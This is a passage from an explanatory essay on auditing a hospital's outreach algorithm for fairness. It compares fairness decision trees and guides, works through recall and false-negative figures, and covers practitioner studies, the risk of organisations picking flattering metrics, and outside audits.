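An auditor who chooses to focus on errors must then decide whether to trust the labels. The handbook says most datasets have trustworthy labels, which is too generous given what arrests, medical costs and managers' ratings leave out. If the auditor distrusts the labels, the handbook's decision tree leads to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision stay the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Testing this needs a diagram of how group membership affects everything else in the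 data, which the handbook says people struggle to agree on. The tree has no branch for finding a better label, although doing so did the most good in the case of medical costs.

Next, the practitioner decides whether the algorithm's use is punitive or assistive. This is easy for this hospital because a nurse's call is meant to help, but it is much harder for a child welfare agency.

For assistive uses, the auditor then decides whether the programme can reach most people in need or only a small fraction. The hospital has 500 places for 600 people in need, enough for most of them, but the model finds only 330. "A small fraction" leads to equal recall, while "most people" leads to three options, one of which is equal false negative rates. Equal recall and equal false negative rates are the same requirement, but when groups differ, the ratio between them can depend heavily on which rate is compared,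 as the Los Angeles figures showed. *Aequitas* describes one limit that allows a group's rate to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference group's. Under that limit, a programme that reached 10% of the people in need in the reference group and 5% in another would fail on recall (a ratio of 0.5) but pass on the false negative rate (1.06).

At the last branch, the auditor picks the people whose treatment matters most.

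| People of most concern | Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Missed patients as a share of the whole group | 8% | 5.5% |
| People who get no call | Missed patients as a share of those not selected | 9.5% | 6% |
| People with need | Missed patients as a share of those admitted | 40% | 55% |

Group A is worse off on two of these measures and group B on the other. The tree doesn't determine which measure to use, but the hospital has a good reason to prefer the last row. Group A's figures are higher in the other rows because it has twice as many emergencies, whereas the last row shows what a patient who will need help wants to know, which is the chance of getting it. The model serves group B clearly worse on that measure.

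### Where other guides lead

*A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) offers a flowchart with twelve criteria, including the type of model, any legal requirement for equal selection and whether base rates differ. The hospital's base rates differ (20% and 10%), so the flowchart leads it to compare scores instead of yes-or-no selections. Because missed patients matter most and relatively few patients are admitted, the flowchart ends at the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a list stays as it grows to include more of the people in need.

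The hospital would have switched to this measure because its base rates differ, but the measure is a poor fit because it also depends on the base rate. A model that ranked patients at random would score about 0.20 in group A and 0.10 in group B because emergencies are more common in group A.

The two guides also conflict directly. If an auditor suspects biased data, the Amsterdam tree directs them away from error rates, while Barr and colleagues recommend group measures because these compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Caution about error rates seems right here, since a biased record can distort that comparison, although Barr and colleagues acknowledge that their flowchart can't detect every bias in the data. For predictions of reoffending, the tree directs the auditor to compare false positives because detention is punitive, whereas Barr and colleagues emphasise recall, arguing that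 mistakes by parole boards do society a lot of harm.

Barr and colleagues warn that their flowchart may be too prescriptive and overlook the details of a particular case. They also caution against applying it across cultures without local advice, because they drew mostly on Western research.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp start with the reason for caring about fairness in a given setting. An auditor first chooses a specific interpretation of fairness, such as consistent procedures in a court or equitable access in healthcare. The auditor then identifies the parts of that interpretation and combines them into a weighted measure. For the hospital, equitable access could mean that equally ill patients have equal chances of a call, which again suggests comparing recall. An auditor using this method has to give reasons that others can challenge, but people who disagree about the interpretation or the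 weights will still arrive at different measures.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also reject the easier option of reporting every metric. Somebody still has to decide whether the system is acceptable, and the impossibility theorems mean that some metrics will usually look bad.

Official guidance leaves the choice of fairness metric open, so a hospital could follow it carefully and still choose the wrong one. According to Barr and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires the documentation for a high-risk system to describe its performance for the groups it is meant for, but the Act does not define bias or fairness. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2022) classifies the ways bias can enter a system, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organisation manages its AI. Barr and colleagues found no universal definition of fairness in the standards or the research.

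### Taking the lender's result to the hospital

The guides agree more about the process than about the metric. Between them, they suggest a sequence of steps that the hospital can follow.

A practitioner should begin by naming the decision and who is affected by each kind of mistake. At the lender, a false positive is a person who would have repaid but doesn't get a loan. At the hospital, a false positive is a patient who gets an unnecessary call, which mostly just takes some of a nurse's time. The serious mistake there is missing someone who is about to become very ill.

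The hospital can then restate the lender's finding without the word "positive" by saying that, in each group, the lender turns away the same share of the people who should have received a loan. The hospital's equivalent would be to miss the same share of the people in each group who should have received a call, which means equal false negative rates. The hospital can therefore adopt the lender's aim, but not the setting in the lender's software. If the lender had treated repayment as the positive outcome, the same result would have been called "equal false negative rates", and the company would have offered the hospital the right metric by luck.

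The practitioner should next check the labels and any missing outcomes, starting with those in the lender's own data. The lender tested its model on old loans it had approved under looser rules, so the 10% figure describes only the kinds of people it used to accept.

The hospital can see admissions for both selected and unselected patients, but admissions don't capture all need, because some people who needed care will have gone to another hospital or stayed at home. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) adds that an input can be informative for one group and not for another. For example, asking about a "red rash" helps to identify a skin condition only on certain skin colours. The hospital could ask nurses to review a random sample of unselected patients in each group for needs that the admissions data missed.

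The hospital should then recompute the result on its own data, with a margin of error. The model flagged 60% of the patients in group A who were later admitted and 45% of those in group B, a gap of 15 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 23. The hospital should also check that the gap remains under other reasonable versions of the analysis.

Suppose the hospital changes the training penalty to target false negative rates and adds records from community clinics. It tests the new model on another year of patients from before the outreach, with the same number of admissions in each group. The model now finds 56% of admissions in group A and 54% in group B. The gap is 2 points, with an interval from 6 points in group B's favour to 10 points in group A's.

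Before settling on this measure, the hospital should consult the people it affects. The City of Amsterdam recommends that data scientists and decision-makers meet with a representative sample of those people and use simulated results to show the gaps that could arise. Patients might point out that many people in group B can't answer the phone at work. The hospital would then need to compare the share of patients in each group whom nurses speak to, which no metric in the tree covers. *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how people affected by AI assess its fairness, notes that toolkits typically include only common metrics shaped by the habits of AI experts.

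The hospital also needs its own legal advice, because the rules on using race differ between lending and healthcare. A lawyer should check the use of race in training and any plan to set separate cutoffs by race. The City of Amsterdam sensibly advises against adopting the four-fifths rule and recommends a limit that suits each use.

Finally, the hospital should record its assumptions and monitor the programme. The record should cover the label, the groups, the period, the number of places, the chosen measure and who chose it. Monitoring is harder than it sounds, because successful outreach changes the outcomes. For example, calls might prevent half of the admissions among correctly selected patients in group A but only a quarter in group B.

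| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would be admitted without outreach | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, patients the model selects | 224 | 108 |
| Selected patients still admitted after a call | 112 | 81 |
| Missed patients, all admitted | 176 | 92 |
| True recall | 56% | 54% |
| Recall that the new records show | 39% | 47% |

The model would seem to favour group B, when in fact the calls are helping group B less. To avoid this error, the hospital could withhold calls from a small random sample of patients and measure recall among them. Withholding calls is easier to justify when there aren't enough places for everyone.

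After these steps, the hospital can claim something like this: "In records from before the programme began, our model identified 56% of the patients in group A who went on to have an emergency admission and 54% of those in group B. The true gap could be as large as 10 percentage points." It can't yet claim that it meets both groups' needs equally or that both benefit equally from the calls. The lender's result gave the hospital an aim and a method worth trying, but it is not evidence for any part of the claim.

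### How practitioners use fairness tools

Few organisations seem to work this carefully. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build AI systems, with experience across 23 countries. Only three used explicit fairness metrics, eleven relied on general measures such as accuracy, which can hide a gap between groups, and twelve did little or no fairness evaluation. Ten had no official record of their fairness requirements.

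The interviews suggest that a lack of guidance is only part of the problem. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 participants left it out of the decision, and only four treated it as a core value. One participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". A better decision tree would do little for a team like that unless a client or regulator required the team to use it. The sample is small and can't show how common these habits are across the industry, but the researchers found no clear differences by role, seniority or region.

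People who use fairness toolkits often struggle with them. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises interviews with 20 practitioners about toolkits that included Aequitas. They wanted tools that were easier to use and supported more kinds of model. In another study of 11 practitioners, beginners found the toolkits difficult and asked for teaching material inside them. Buyl and De Bie cite evidence that practitioners find it hard to adapt toolkits to their own systems.

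Earlier research also did little to help practitioners choose a metric. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) notes that two interview studies, one of which also surveyed 267 practitioners, described people's difficulties but did not link them to suitable metrics.

Consulting people outside the technical team also has problems. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a fairness dashboard with 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers. The dashboard used invented data to show four metrics for a system that recommends job vacancies. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly identified the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic they had chosen. But the median score on a test of understanding rose only from 39.6% to 43.2% after about 17 minutes with the tool.

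Participants could find the right group without understanding the metrics, probably because the dashboard displayed the worst scores prominently. Those who already knew something about fairness metrics felt they understood the tool much better, but they scored only slightly higher on the test, and that difference could be due to chance. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whose opinion should count most in a meeting about metrics. Verheyden and colleagues recommend short comprehension checks before higher-stakes decisions.

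The paper accidentally shows how confusing these metrics are. It defines the "impact ratio" as a group's rate of receiving suggestions divided by the most privileged group's rate, so a ratio near 1 means the two rates are nearly equal. Later, it calls the belief that a high ratio indicates fairness a misunderstanding, even though that belief is correct under the paper's own definition.

None of this research shows that following a guide leads to fairer decisions. The interview studies record what people do and find difficult. Verheyden and colleagues measured understanding, but their study had no comparison group working without the dashboard and involved no real decisions. Barr and colleagues demonstrate their flowchart on three hypothetical cases, and *Aequitas* offers only usage figures as evidence of impact, such as 1,300 unique users of its web application. The steps above are worth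 following because each can catch a known kind of error, but nobody has tested the whole sequence. Researchers could test it by giving several teams the same case, giving only some of them a guide, and comparing the systems they approve.

### Cost, comparison and flattering metrics

One objection to local tailoring is that it requires too much data. Suppose the hospital decides that a gap above 5 points would be unacceptable. The interval for the measured gap extends to 10 points, so the new model hasn't met that standard. If the measured gap stayed at 2 points, the hospital would need about eight times as many patients to rule out a gap above 5. Few hospitals could collect that much data alone.

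Some steps take much less work, though. Restating the lender's finding in plain words takes a few minutes and would have revealed the most serious problem before anyone trained a model. Organisations can also reuse part of the work. Verheyden and colleagues expect the structure of their dashboard to suit loans or welfare benefits, but advise choosing the metrics and groups again with people from the new field. A system that detains people also justifies more effort than one that sends reminders.

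Tailoring can also make systems hard to compare. If one hospital reports recall and another reports false positive rates, a regulator can't tell which serves patients better. The simplest solution is for every hospital to publish each group's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives alongside its preferred measure. Readers can then calculate any standard rate, and hospitals that use the same label can pool their data to get narrower intervals.

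The most serious objection is that an organisation that is free to choose a metric can pick a flattering one. The hospital, for example, could truthfully advertise its first model's equal false positive rates and leave out that the model missed 55% of the patients in group B who needed help. Buyl and De Bie call it "ethics-shopping" when companies favour interpretations of fairness that suit their existing goals. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare the practice to greenwashing, in which companies publicise only the environmental figures that make them look good.

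One remedy is for the hospital to choose the main metric, and the gap that would count as failure, before seeing any results. It should give both in writing to somebody outside the project. A software company that has already tested its model on similar patients may know which metric will look best, so the hospital shouldn't let the company choose. The hospital can still report an unexpected problem, as long as it explains that it wasn't looking for that problem at the start.

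Outside audits are another remedy. *Aequitas* recommends that data scientists audit models while building them, and that policymakers or clients run their own audits before accepting a model and periodically afterwards. An outside auditor can choose a metric that the developer would rather avoid. But a company that selects and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, so a regulator or the client should appoint the auditor. Buyl and De Bie stress that ethical commitments have little effect if nothing happens when a company breaks them. An audit will therefore do more good if the hospital's contract lets it reject the model, or stop using it, when the model fails the audit.
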